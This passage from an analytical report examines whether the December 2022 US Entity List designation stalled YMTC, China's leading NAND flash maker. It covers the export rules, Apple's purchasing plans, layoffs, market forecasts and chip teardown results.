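# YMTC on the US Entity List: did the December 2022 designation stall China's leading NAND flash maker?

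## What YMTC makes and what the listing restricted

Wuhan-based Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's largest producer of NAND flash, the memory that keeps data in phones, computers and data centres when the power is off. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that can receive American goods, software and technology only under a licence. At the time, YMTC relied on American machines for some of the hardest steps in its production. Whether the listing stalled the company depends on how a factory builds these chips and on what the law forbade.

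Tsinghua Unigroup, a partly state-owned chip group, founded YMTC in July 2016 to reduce China's dependence on foreign memory, with a planned investment of US$24 billion. YMTC's backers included the Hubei provincial government and the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the central government's chip fund, usually called the Big Fund. YMTC announced mass production of a 32-layer chip in 2018 and of a 64-layer chip in September 2019. It announced a 128-layer chip in April 2020, but only 30 to 40 per cent of the early ones worked in 2020 and 2021. In August 2022 it unveiled a 232-layer chip, only weeks after Micron, the largest American memory maker, launched its own. These layer counts include only active layers, which store data; a finished chip also contains some layers that do not.

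### How a factory builds 3D NAND

A flash cell stores data as electric charge held in an insulating film. Older NAND laid its cells side by side on the surface of the wafer, and makers raised capacity by shrinking them. 3D NAND stacks the cells instead, so capacity grows with the number of layers.

Deposition machines first lay down alternating thin films of two materials, usually silicon oxide and silicon nitride, a hundred times or more. A lithography machine then prints a pattern of round openings on top, and an etching tool uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to drill through the stack at each opening. Deposition machines then line the walls of the holes with the charge-storing film and a thin channel of silicon. Finally, the factory cuts long slits through the stack, dissolves the nitride and fills the gaps with metal. Each point where a metal layer surrounds a hole is one memory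 cell, so a hole through 232 active layers holds 232 cells.

In round figures, if each pair of films is 50 nanometres thick, 128 layers make a stack 6,400 nanometres high, and a hole 100 nanometres wide must be 64 times as deep as it is wide. At 232 layers the ratio would be 116 to 1. Holes this deep and narrow are difficult to etch, so makers often build tall stacks in two or more decks, etching each one separately and lining up the holes. The holes have to stay straight and nearly the same width from top to bottom, because cells behave differently where the hole is narrower. The films also have to be even across the wafer and all the way down the hole.

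Lithography matters less for NAND than for advanced processors. One printing step defines the holes for every layer in a deck, and the openings are coarse enough for older machines, so a NAND maker does not need the extreme ultraviolet scanners that the newest processors require. It does need deep etching and good deposition, and American companies were strong in both. Lam Research was the leading supplier of etching tools for NAND, and Applied Materials sold both etching and deposition tools.

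Every NAND chip needs control circuits that find the right cells, read them and pass data in and out. Other makers long built these circuits on the same wafer as the cells, beside or beneath the stack, so the circuits had to withstand the heat of making the stack. YMTC's own design, Xtacking, puts the cells and circuits on two separate wafers, which are then joined face to face by hybrid bonding. Machines polish both surfaces flat, treat them with plasma, align them and press them together. Heating then makes the facing copper contacts expand and fuse, connecting the circuits directly to the cells opposite.

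Making the memory cells and the circuits on separate wafers let YMTC choose a faster process for the circuits and develop both halves at the same time. Each square millimetre of chip can also hold more data, because the circuits take up little or no room beside the cells. The design requires a second wafer and a demanding extra step to bond the two. Xtacking went through several later generations, but the memory wafer still needs deep holes made by the etching tool.

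### The path to the listing

Pressure on YMTC began in Congress. In July 2021 Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Bill Hagerty wrote to ask the Secretary of Commerce to add YMTC to the Entity List. They argued that the company would help Beijing drive American competitors out of the memory business through unfair trade, and that it had close ties to the Communist Party and the army. Senator Marco Rubio pointed to the same ties in April 2022, after reports that Apple might buy YMTC's chips. More legislators pressed the White House that September, after a report that YMTC had supplied Huawei, a telecoms company already on the list.

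The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2024 that Micron, a rival of YMTC, had lobbied the US government in 2022 to block exports to YMTC. The report does not establish that the lobbying was decisive, and the legal text of the listing contains no argument about competition.

The first formal step came on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put YMTC and 30 other Chinese organisations on its Unverified List. The list covers foreign buyers whose good faith American officials have been unable to check. According to Export Compliance Daily (2022), exporters could no longer use licence exceptions for these buyers and had to obtain a statement from them before certain shipments. Trade could otherwise continue. The bureau also issued guidance that day on what might lead it to move a company from the Unverified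 List to the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added YMTC to the Entity List ten weeks later. Its announcement, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), attributed the listing to reasons unrelated to the prevention of an end-use check. The bureau removed YMTC from the Unverified List at the same time because its policy is not to keep a company on both lists.

### What the December 2022 rule requires

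The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), took effect on 16 December 2022. It covers YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and a third company, Hefei Core Storage Electronic. The stated ground is a "risk of diversion to parties on the Entity List", among them Huawei and Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras. The rule does not accuse YMTC of a past diversion, and it discloses none of the "information" behind the finding. The press announcement specifies that the products at risk of diversion were the listed companies' own, which suggests the concern was more about YMTC's memory reaching Huawei than about American tools leaving Wuhan. The same announcement placed thirty other organisations under a different heading, support for China's military modernisation.

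The listing requires a licence for all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the body of US export rules, from screws to etching tools. These items include goods shipped from the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods with enough controlled American content, which for China generally means more than a quarter of the value. Applications face a presumption of denial, meaning that the bureau will normally refuse them. Goods already on their way on 16 December could still arrive. The committee of government departments that manages the list adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so getting off the list is harder than getting on.

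The rule published in the Federal Register did not apply footnote 4 to YMTC, as it did to 21 other organisations that develop, make or sell artificial intelligence chips. This footnote applies a foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts.

The listing therefore allowed a Japanese or Dutch toolmaker to keep selling to YMTC from its own factories if its machines stayed below the threshold for American content, though other US rules and its own government's export law still applied. In practice, this exception was limited because many foreign machines contain American components, which suppliers had to count toward the threshold. Even so, a listing with footnote 4 would have restricted much more of YMTC's supply chain.

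### One etching tool under two sets of rules

Broader controls were already in force when YMTC was listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued on 7 October, the day YMTC joined the Unverified List, restricted supplies to advanced chip factories in China, whoever owned them. For NAND, the rule covers factories that make chips with "128 layers or more". Exporters need a licence for any item they know will be used in chip production at such a factory. The bureau presumes denial for Chinese-owned plants but decides case by case for plants whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. The rule was therefore less of a threat to Samsung's NAND plant in Xi'an than to YMTC.

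The two measures overlap for American etching tools. These tools need a steady supply of spare parts because the plasma that cuts the wafer slowly wears away the inside of the machine. US rules often let exporters send replacement parts without a licence, but the October rules allow no licence exceptions for factories above the threshold, so the ban affected machines YMTC already owned as well as those it hoped to buy.

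| Case | October 2022 rules | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| New American etching tool for a plant making 232-layer NAND | Licence needed, denial presumed | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| Spare part for an American tool already in that plant | Licence needed, denial presumed | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| The same tool for a plant known to make only 64-layer NAND | Not covered | Licence needed, denial presumed |
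| American engineer servicing a Japanese tool in the 232-layer plant | Licence needed, denial presumed | Not covered |
| Japanese tool with little American content, sold and serviced by non-Americans | Not covered | Not covered |

The third case is less of a loophole than it looks, because a plant that makes both 64-layer and 232-layer chips counts as advanced, and an exporter who does not know whether a factory counts as advanced still needs a licence for chipmaking tools. The fourth case comes from a separate part of the October rules, which restricts what American companies and individuals may do even with equipment that US export law does not otherwise cover.

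For YMTC's leading products, the Entity List mostly repeated a prohibition that was ten weeks old. It also extended the restrictions to older products and to general supplies and software for any purpose, and it applied to YMTC by name, regardless of the number of layers in the chips a given plant made. The overlap makes the listing's effect harder to judge. If YMTC lost access to American etching tools for its 232-layer line, the October rules would have been enough to cause the loss, so it cannot be attributed to the listing alone.

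The rules around the listing have changed since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the October 2022 controls after a year. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a further package in December 2024 created two more foreign direct product rules, revised the controls on chip production and introduced a footnote 5 for selected names on the Entity List. A foreign toolmaker can therefore no longer judge what it may sell in China from the 2022 texts alone. In September 2025 the bureau also extended Entity List terms to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but suspended the change within weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension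 to 10 January 2027. Congress has also been considering the MATCH Act, which would tighten the tool controls again.

### The Pentagon's list

The Defense Department keeps a separate list of what it calls Chinese military companies, which press reports often confuse with the Entity List. The department added YMTC in January 2024, left it out of an updated version in February 2026 and included it again on 8 June 2026. The effect of the February version is unclear. DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026) reports that YMTC returned to the list along with CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers. But Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026) reports that CXMT stayed on the list after a June review.

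The Pentagon's list bars the companies on it from direct US defence contracts from 30 June 2026, as Tech Times reported in *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). It does not stop anyone from selling tools to YMTC. The wider harm is to companies' reputations, and Chinese companies also fear that tougher sanctions could follow, according to Liu (2026) in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*. YMTC has denied supplying its technology for military use.

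### What "stalled" would mean

A chipmaker can fall behind in one respect and advance in another, so this report uses four measures to judge whether YMTC stalled. The first is technology, which compares YMTC's chips with those its rivals sold at the same date, by number of active layers and by bit density (gigabits per square millimetre). The second is output, measured by how many wafers YMTC processes and its share of all NAND storage capacity shipped worldwide. The third is customers, in particular whether YMTC can sell to large foreign brands and data centres or mainly to Chinese buyers and the cheaper end of the market. The fourth is cost, which covers what YMTC and its state backers had to spend to replace the tools, parts and services they could no longer buy, and whether the business could earn that money back.

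## The setback of 2022 and 2023: Apple, tools and jobs

YMTC's first large loss of 2022 came in October, when Apple shelved a plan it had been preparing to use the company's flash in iPhones. American toolmakers left the Wuhan plant the same month, and the Commerce Department listed YMTC two months later. By early 2023 there were reports of layoffs, cancelled orders and a second factory without machines.

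### Apple's plan to buy YMTC flash

On 31 March 2022 Rubio (2022) wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, about reports that Apple was considering YMTC's chips, and called it unacceptable that iPhone sales might strengthen the Chinese military. In July a bipartisan group of senators, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, accused YMTC of selling memory to Huawei in breach of export rules and urged the Biden administration to put the company on the Entity List.

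The dispute became public in September, after a media report that YMTC would supply the new iPhone 14. Rubio said Apple was "playing with fire", according to *US lawmakers warn Apple on using Chinese group’s chips in new iPhone* (The Irish Times, 2022). McCaul argued that Apple would pass on know-how to YMTC, and that Chinese subsidies would let YMTC undercut the whole memory market. Apple answered that none of its products contained YMTC chips. It said it was evaluating them for some iPhones sold in China but was not considering them for phones sold elsewhere. Later that month, Rubio and Senator Mark Warner asked the Director of National Intelligence for a public review of the risks, according to *Warner, Rubio Urge DNI to Review Risk Chinese Chipmaker YMTC Presents* (Senator Warner's office, 2022).

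On 17 October Nikkei Asia reported, citing unnamed sources, that Apple had put the plan on hold. Apple had already finished a months-long process to certify YMTC's 128-layer chip, according to the passage quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple freezes plan to use China’s YMTC chips amid mounting political pressure* (2022). The first chips were to go into iPhones for the Chinese market, but Inquirer Business' *Apple freezes plans to use China’s YMTC chips* (2022) reports that Apple was considering eventually buying up to 40 per cent of the flash for all iPhones from YMTC. Phones for China alone could hardly have used that much. Price was part of the attraction, as YMTC's chips were 20 per cent cheaper than its rivals', according to TechNode's *Apple pauses plan to source YMTC storage chips* (2022).

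The October rules restricted what Americans could supply to YMTC, but Apple was still free to buy from it. Apple probably paused more because of the threats from Congress, and perhaps because it doubted that a factory cut off from American parts could deliver. The December listing came too late to have caused the pause, though it may have helped prolong it.

### Apple's second attempt in 2026

Apple turned back to Chinese memory makers when chips ran short because manufacturers had shifted to supplying AI servers. Apple had also raised the prices of Macs and iPads. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Apple was talking to both CXMT and YMTC but had not concluded a deal. Apple's lobbying in Washington had started with CXMT, which it wanted the Commerce Department to guarantee it would not add to the Entity List, according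 to Financial Times reporting summarised by The Next Web (2026). YMTC was already on the list, which made it the more awkward supplier.

Accounts differ on where Apple meant to sell the devices. MacRumors' *Senators Demand Apple Commit to Not Buying Chinese Memory Chips* (2026) reports that Apple told lawmakers the chips would go into products for the Chinese market, leaving more Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron memory for other countries. InternetUA's *Apple опинилася під тиском Сенату США через китайські чіпи* (2026), a Ukrainian article that cites Bloomberg, reports that Apple also sought approval for other markets outside the United States. Apple took its case to senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a press report republished by Senator Banks's office (2026).

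In July, Micron urged the Trump administration to reject Apple's plan, naming both Chinese companies, according to iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). *Micron fights to kill Apple’s Chinese memory chip plan* (Chawake, 2026) reports that Micron warned the purchases could devastate the American chip industry.

On 29 July seven senators from both parties asked Apple to commit by 21 August to keeping CXMT and YMTC memory out of every product, wherever it was sold. In their letter, published by Senator Schumer's office (2026), they argued that Apple could not be relied on to use the chips only in devices sold in China, because extending their use worldwide would be "a single procurement decision away". They also asked what technical information Apple had shared with the two companies. The senators cited YMTC's place on the Entity List,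 along with the Pentagon's list and a law that bars federal agencies from buying products with either company's chips from December 2027. The 2022 listing was thus still making it harder for YMTC to win a foreign customer, although it was only one of the senators' arguments. Because of the listing, Apple might also need a Commerce Department licence to give YMTC technical information.

Apple does not appear to have answered the senators publicly. In August Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration opposed the plan, though Apple might proceed anyway (iClarified, 2026, *Commerce Secretary Opposes Apple's Chinese Memory Chip Plan*). According to a rumour later that month, the White House would approve the purchases after President Xi Jinping visited in September, but Evans (2026), in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory*, noted that the rumour relied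 heavily on a single social media post. John Ternus, who succeeded Cook on 1 September, has since called the shortage a crisis and said that Apple was exploring every avenue to secure components (Kitson, 2026, *Apple CEO John Ternus calls shortage of memory chips a “serious crisis”*). Apple had announced no purchase from YMTC by the end of July, and none seems to have followed.

### The toolmakers leave Wuhan

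American suppliers acted within days of the October rules. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Lam Research and KLA, which makes inspection and measuring machines, had pulled their staff out of YMTC, suspended support for machines already in the plant and stopped installing new ones. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2023) reported that both companies had halted sales and service, which left mass production of the 232-layer chip in doubt.

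Engineers must install a chipmaking tool and tune it to the factory's process before it is of much use, and the toolmaker's own staff usually do much of that work. YMTC could keep running the American machines it had already tuned as long as it had spare parts and could make repairs itself. Equipping a new production line was much harder, because a line cannot produce chips until every step works, even if Chinese or Japanese machines can handle most of the steps.

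YMTC also lost its chief executive, Simon Yang, who stepped down in September 2022, before the US banned Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants. Yang reportedly held a US passport, and some accounts link the departure to the ban despite the timing.

Weeks before YMTC's listing, the toolmakers quickly told investors how much revenue they expected to lose because of the rules. Lam said in October 2022 that it expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, and Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in a single quarter. These estimates covered all the companies' affected business in China, not just YMTC's orders.

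### Jobs, orders and the second factory

The reports of early 2023 rely on a few mostly unnamed people. Cao and Pan, in *Top Chinese memory chip maker YMTC said to be laying off*, based the 10 per cent figure on one source, who said the company had picked out "underperformers" in its 2022 reviews. They also spoke to a dismissed employee, who put the cuts at 5 to 10 per cent across almost all departments. The employee had written online that YMTC wanted more than 400,000 yuan (about $59,000) back for a subsidised flat. YMTC did not respond to the reporters.

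Caixin's *Yangtze Memory Kicks Terminated Workers Out of Apartments* (2023) reports the same range of 5 to 10 per cent from several employees. In *US sanctions derail China chipmakers’ expansion plans*, a Nikkei Asia report from the Wuhan site reprinted by Communications Today, an engineer described cuts of about 10 per cent in a single department and a freeze on hiring graduates. Ten per cent is therefore the top of the range for the company as a whole. Cao and Pan put the workforce at nearly 6,000, and Caixin at more than 10,000. These figures imply that YMTC dismissed somewhere between 300 and 1,000 people.

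The evidence for the cancelled orders is thinner. In *Tech war*, one unnamed source told Pan that YMTC had cancelled up to 70 per cent of its orders from Naura, a leading Chinese maker of etching and deposition tools, over the previous four months. Naura declined to comment. Some retellings report this as a 70 per cent cut in all equipment orders, which the source did not claim. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Flash Maker Slashes Jobs Amid Sanctions* combined the reports of layoffs and cancellations but cited no new source.

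YMTC needed no American permission to buy from Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, but the export controls still led it to cut its orders, probably because it had no use for Naura's machines on a line that lacked American ones. Arisa Liu, a researcher at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, gave Pan a broader reason, that YMTC faced great uncertainty over both production and sales. But by April 2023 YMTC had placed big new orders with Naura and other domestic suppliers, according to industry sources cited in South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

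The delay to the second factory is the best documented of these setbacks. YMTC broke ground in 2020 on a plant costing around 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), which was meant to triple its capacity and start up in late 2022. When Nikkei Asia visited the site in early 2023, workers had set up the electrical equipment but had not begun installing chipmaking tools, and nobody there knew when production would start. Another *Tech war* article by Pan had also cited a source who warned of a postponement. The plant eventually opened, and by April 2026 YMTC was running two factories with a combined capacity of about 200,000 wafers a month, according to the Reuters sources cited in Evertiq's *YMTC plans new fabs to boost capacity amid rising US-China tensions* (2026).

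### How much of this the listing caused

YMTC would have had a bad winter even without export controls. NAND prices fell by more than half from late 2021 as demand for phones and computers weakened, and YMTC's Chinese customers were ordering less. Semiconductor Engineering's *Week In Review* (2023) cites a forecast that prices would fall a further 5 to 10 per cent in the second quarter of 2023.

Rivals made cuts as deep or deeper. Micron, which faced no American controls on its tools, announced in December 2022 that it would shed about 10 per cent of its staff (Fortune, 2022). It later raised the figure to around 15 per cent of some 49,000 employees, according to TechPowerUp. SK Hynix halved its capital spending for 2023 and reportedly delayed a second NAND plant in Dalian (Tom's Hardware, *SK Hynix May Sell Yet-to-Be Completed Chinese Fab*, 2023), though it is a weaker comparison because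 the October rules also complicated the supply of tools to Dalian. Still, dismissing up to a tenth of staff was not unusual for a memory maker that winter, so the layoffs are weak evidence that the listing hurt YMTC.

YMTC's founding shareholder, Tsinghua Unigroup, had also collapsed. It defaulted on its debts in November 2020 and entered a court-led restructuring in July 2021, and in January 2022 the press reported that it had scrapped plans to expand memory production. The Big Fund and local authorities took over the management of YMTC. The insolvency may explain why YMTC had less money and more modest plans by 2022, but not why its second factory in Wuhan received no tools, since the building was already standing and YMTC still planned to open it late that year.

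American policy clearly affected YMTC's access to tools, but Lam's engineers left in October, before the listing, and the Naura cancellations also began around then. Forecasts by the market research firm TrendForce allow a rough separation of the effects of the October and December measures. TrendForce first expected YMTC's output in 2023, measured in bits of storage, to grow by 60 per cent. It cut this to 18 per cent when YMTC joined the Unverified List in October, according to Blocks and Files, and to a fall of 7 per cent after the listing in December. Thus 42 of the 67 percentage points cut from the forecast came before the listing. These are only forecasts, and the slump probably accounts for part of both cuts. TrendForce also lowered its growth forecast for the whole market from 32.1 to 20.2 per cent, and YMTC was too small to explain all of that.

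At least some foreign customers other than Apple probably also pulled back before the listing. TrendForce's *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022) reports that computer makers outside China had stopped testing YMTC's solid-state drives, which they had planned to approve for their machines. The report came out on 16 December, a day after the government announced the listing. The prospect of a listing, which the press and Congress had discussed for months, could have deterred these buyers, but so could the October rules.

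### The case that the listing worked

Senator Schumer was the listing's most prominent supporter. *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* (Alper, 2022) reports that he called YMTC an immediate threat to national security and said the administration had to act swiftly to deny it "even an inch" of military or economic advantage. He was still claiming credit for the listing in 2026, in a statement from his office titled *Citing core national security and economic reasons*. The same statement promotes the MATCH Act, which would further restrict the supply of tools to YMTC's factories. Wanting a new law is consistent with supporting the listing, but it suggests that Schumer did not think the existing controls had contained the company.

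Some analysts also expected American policy to hold YMTC back. Nicolas Gaudois, who headed Asia-Pacific technology research at the bank UBS, told Pan that it was limiting the company's ability to add capacity for advanced chips. This was true of the second factory, at least for a time. When prices recovered, SK Hynix and Micron could go back to buying American tools, but YMTC could not, because the restrictions did not end with the slump.

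The October 2022 rules already covered YMTC's advanced lines when the company was listed that December. The listing had a wider legal reach, and the formal designation made it harder for YMTC to sell abroad. It also made relief less likely, because a later relaxation of the rules on advanced factories would not have lifted the listing's restrictions. None of these effects shows that the listing itself emptied the second factory.

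### The forecast that YMTC would leave the market

TrendForce went further than most in December 2022, warning that YMTC might leave the 3D NAND market by 2024. It expected that without toolmakers' parts and technical support, YMTC would struggle to raise output or increase the share of working chips on its 128-layer and 232-layer wafers. Rivals would meanwhile move their main production past 200 layers and perhaps close to 300. The extra layers would lower their cost per bit, so a company stuck with older chips would have to sell at shrinking margins. Most foreign buyers would stay away, leaving YMTC to rely on mainland China. TrendForce thought that unless YMTC got off the Entity List, it would have to go back to older flat NAND or make simple logic chips.

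YMTC was still on the list when it shipped 14 per cent of the world's NAND in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung with 25 per cent and SK Hynix with 22 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). TrendForce was right that American parts and service would be hard to get, but wrong to assume that YMTC could not advance without them.

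## What teardowns of YMTC's chips showed

Outsiders could check TrendForce's forecast because YMTC kept selling its flash in ordinary consumer drives. YMTC said little about the chips inside, so specialist companies bought the drives and took them apart to measure the chips. They made four important finds between November 2022 and early 2025. Three of the chips were at or near the top of the industry in bit density, but one from 2024 had about 70 fewer layers than its predecessor.

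### How a teardown works

Analysts X-ray the drive's memory packages and then open them. Each package usually holds a stack of several identical chips, or dies. The analysts measure the area of one die, slice through it and photograph the cut edge with an electron microscope to count the layers. *NAND Comparison 2026*, by the French research company Yole Group, applies these methods to chips from five makers.

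A die that stores 1 terabit (1,024 gigabits) on 68.15 square millimetres has a bit density of 15.03 Gb/mm². Bit density is a fair way to compare companies if their chips store the same number of bits in each cell.

A teardown proves that YMTC could make a chip well enough to sell it. It cannot show what share of the chips on each wafer worked, how many YMTC made, what they cost, or when YMTC bought the machines that made them. Yole Group does publish costs, but it simulates them, and its *YMTC 294L 3D NAND* lists yields under "hypotheses".

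### Two chips with 232 active layers

The Canadian company TechInsights made the first find in November 2022, a month before the listing, when it identified YMTC's 232-layer TLC chip inside a 2-terabyte drive from Hikvision, the camera maker. *YMTC 232L Xtacking3.0* (Choe, 2023) called it the first chip with more than 200 layers that TechInsights had found on the market. The chip used Xtacking 3.0, the third version of YMTC's two-wafer design, and its density of 15.03 Gb/mm² was 76 per cent higher than that of YMTC's 128-layer chip. Choe also reported YMTC flash in a Huawei phone, the Mate Xs 2, which bears on Washington's stated worry about where YMTC's products would end up.

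Micron had just begun shipping a 232-layer TLC chip that stored 14.6 Gb/mm², about 3 per cent less than YMTC's. YMTC's lead was much wider over the older 176-layer chips from Samsung and Micron, which Yole Group's *YMTC 232-layer 3D NAND memory* puts at 10.9 and 10.29 Gb/mm² respectively. Samsung had samples of a 236-layer chip, SK Hynix was still developing a 238-layer chip, and Kioxia of Japan was mass-producing 112-layer chips.

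Yole puts the YMTC chip's density at 15.47 gigabits per square millimetre, the figure most press reports repeat. That implies a die of about 66.2 square millimetres, 3 per cent smaller than TechInsights measured, so the two companies probably placed the edge of the die differently.

TechInsights predicted that YMTC would be the "uncontested" leader in NAND technology before 2030, according to Pan in *China’s top memory chip maker YMTC takes latest step*.

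In October 2023 TechInsights found a YMTC QLC chip, also with 232 active layers, in the Ti600 drive. YMTC's consumer brand ZhiTai had begun selling the drive in July. At 19.8 Gb/mm², the chip was the densest NAND on the market, according to TechInsights' *China Does It Again* (2023). Micron and Solidigm, the former Intel flash business, were still developing 232-layer QLC chips. Samsung was waiting for its next generation to use QLC, and SK Hynix was concentrating on TLC. TechInsights suggested that the memory slump had given YMTC an opportunity because many rivals were focused on cutting costs.

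YMTC set the record with a layer count it had already reached before the controls. QLC stores four bits in a cell where TLC stores three, so the same cells hold a third more data. A third more than the TLC chip's 15.03 is 20.04, close to the density TechInsights measured. YMTC did have to read four bits reliably from one cell, which is difficult.

### Fewer layers in 2024

The next find was the first Xtacking 4.0 chip, in a special edition of ZhiTai's TiPlus7100 drive named after the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, which went on sale in August 2024. TechInsights' *YMTC's New Xtacking4.0* reports 160 active layers and 180 in total, compared with 232 and 253 in the Hikvision drive's chip.

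The die stores 512 gigabits on 40.44 square millimetres, a density of 12.66 Gb/mm². This is about 18 per cent below Yole's figure of 15.47 for the 232-layer TLC chip and 16 per cent below TechInsights' figure of 15.03. The second comparison is better because TechInsights measured both dies. Micron had achieved a higher density two years earlier.

The number of active layers fell by 31 per cent, but density fell much less because YMTC packed the cells more tightly within each layer. Each active layer held about 22 per cent more data per square millimetre than before. TechInsights' *YMTC Xtacking4.0* describes a new arrangement of the vertical holes that leaves out unused holes.

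YMTC may have shortened the stack because it had lost access to American etching tools. The die carries a mark like two mountain peaks instead of the usual label. TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* tentatively links the mark to a rumoured YMTC project to switch to Chinese suppliers and machines, named "Wudang Shan" after a mountain. TechInsights believes YMTC made the die smaller and simpler to cope with lower yields from immature Chinese equipment. A single defect spoils less of the wafer when the dies are small.

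A shorter stack is easier to etch because its holes are shallower relative to their width. The 232-layer chip's stack is about 12 micrometres high, and Yole calculates that a hole etched through all of it at once would have been 109 times as deep as it was wide. YMTC built the stack in two decks, of 128 and 125 layers, which cut the ratio to about 55 for each hole. If YMTC also built the 180 layers of the 2024 chip in two decks, with the same layer spacing and hole width, the ratio would be about 39, which a less capable machine could manage more easily.

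YMTC may also have wanted a cheaper product. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker ships record-breakers* lists two TLC chips, one with more layers than the other, for each of Xtacking 3.0 and Xtacking 4.0, which suggests that YMTC planned them as pairs. (It gives the 4.0 model with fewer layers 128 active layers, but TechInsights counted 160 on the chip itself.) The 2024 die has the same capacity as YMTC's old 128-layer TLC chip but is a third smaller and 49 per cent denser.

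Both explanations could be true, since a cheaper chip with a shorter stack would have been a sensible first product for Chinese machines. The law probably did not directly influence the choice of 160 layers, which is still above the 128-layer threshold in the October 2022 rules. YMTC could still make taller stacks, since a much taller one was on sale within months.

### The 294-layer chip

In early 2025, TechInsights found a 1-terabit TLC chip in ZhiTai's TiPro9000 drive. The chip had 294 layers in total, the most TechInsights had seen in a commercial product. heise online's *YMTC* gives a die area of less than 50 square millimetres and a density of about 20.5 Gb/mm². That made the chip slightly denser than YMTC's 2023 QLC chip, even though it stored one fewer bit per cell.

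Part of the gain came from changing the edge of the memory array. Flash makers normally cut the edge of the stack into a staircase so that a separate contact can reach each metal layer, but the steps take up space. Yole found that YMTC had replaced the staircase with connectors between the layers, and reports that the new design made the die more than 25 per cent smaller than the previous generation's.

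Sources disagree about how many of the 294 layers store data. Yole puts the number at 232, and Tom's Hardware expected the same, but heise online reports that TechInsights assumed about 270. The remaining layers are dummies or only select a column of cells, as the Japanese explainer *3D NANDの「層」は何を数えるのか* (セミコン芯聞, 2026) describes.

The higher estimate fits the pattern of YMTC's earlier chips better. Active layers made up 91 per cent of the total in the 128-layer chip, 92 per cent in the 232-layer chip and 89 per cent in the 160-layer chip. The share in the TiPro9000 chip would be 92 per cent with 270 active layers, but only 79 per cent with 232.

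A higher count of active layers would also explain the "267-layer" TLC chip that YMTC was mass-producing by September 2025, according to Li's *YMTC closes gap with global rivals*. That chip may well be the 294-layer design, with 267 of its layers active. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *400层闪存遇瓶颈，日媒称三星与SK海力士向长江存储寻求混合键合专利授权* (2026) treats them as two chips, one in production and the other a sample, but a drive with the 294-layer chip was already on sale in early 2025. Yole examined the chip itself, so 232 active layers remains possible.

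| Drive | Found | Cell type | Active layers | All layers | Density (Gb/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision CC700 | November 2022 | TLC | 232 | 253 | 15.03 |
| ZhiTai Ti600 | October 2023 | QLC | 232 | – | 19.8 |
| ZhiTai TiPlus7100, special edition | 2024 | TLC | 160 | 180 | 12.66 |
| ZhiTai TiPro9000 | Early 2025 | TLC | 232 or about 270 | 294 | About 20.5 |

### Rivals in 2025 and 2026

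The TiPro9000 chip matched the bit density of the best TLC designs of early 2025. Tom's Hardware listed Micron's 276-layer chip at 21.0 Gb/mm², SK Hynix's 321-layer chip at 20 and Samsung's latest at 17. YMTC had an advantage partly because drives with the new Samsung and SK Hynix chips were not yet on sale.

YMTC also used fewer decks than Micron. TechInsights' *NAND Technology Roadmap* describes Micron's 276-layer chip as a three-deck structure, or roughly 92 active layers per deck. YMTC's two decks had 150 and 144 layers, including inactive ones. Holes and films differ between companies, but YMTC was evidently not avoiding deep etching.

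YMTC's rivals have since moved ahead in layer count. Yole's 2026 comparison of the most advanced chips in consumer products still includes YMTC's 294-layer design, alongside SK Hynix's 321-layer chip. Samsung began mass production of its tenth-generation flash in August 2026, according to 凤凰网. At an industry conference that year, Samsung showed a version with more than 400 layers and SK Hynix showed 375-layer flash. YMTC had been preparing designs with more than 300 layers since at least September 2025, but in November 2026 its volume product was still the 267-layer chip.

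### Do the chips prove that the controls failed?

The discovery of YMTC's QLC chip in October 2023 started the argument over export controls. TechInsights saw mounting evidence that China was overcoming trade restrictions more successfully than expected. It compared the chip with the advanced processor it had found in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which was made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Trivium China's *YMTC’s SMIC moment* (2023) used the comparison to ask whether export controls were working. Washington had tried to cut off factories making NAND with 128 layers or more, but YMTC was selling 232-layer chips.

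There were two good replies at the time. The first was that YMTC had the 232-layer design and the tools behind it before the listing. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC Announces Xtacking 3.0 for Faster, Denser 3D TLC NAND* reported that YMTC had presented the design in August 2022. The Hikvision drive was on sale by November. YMTC must have made those chips on machines it already owned, so they showed little about whether it could equip another line or develop a harder process.

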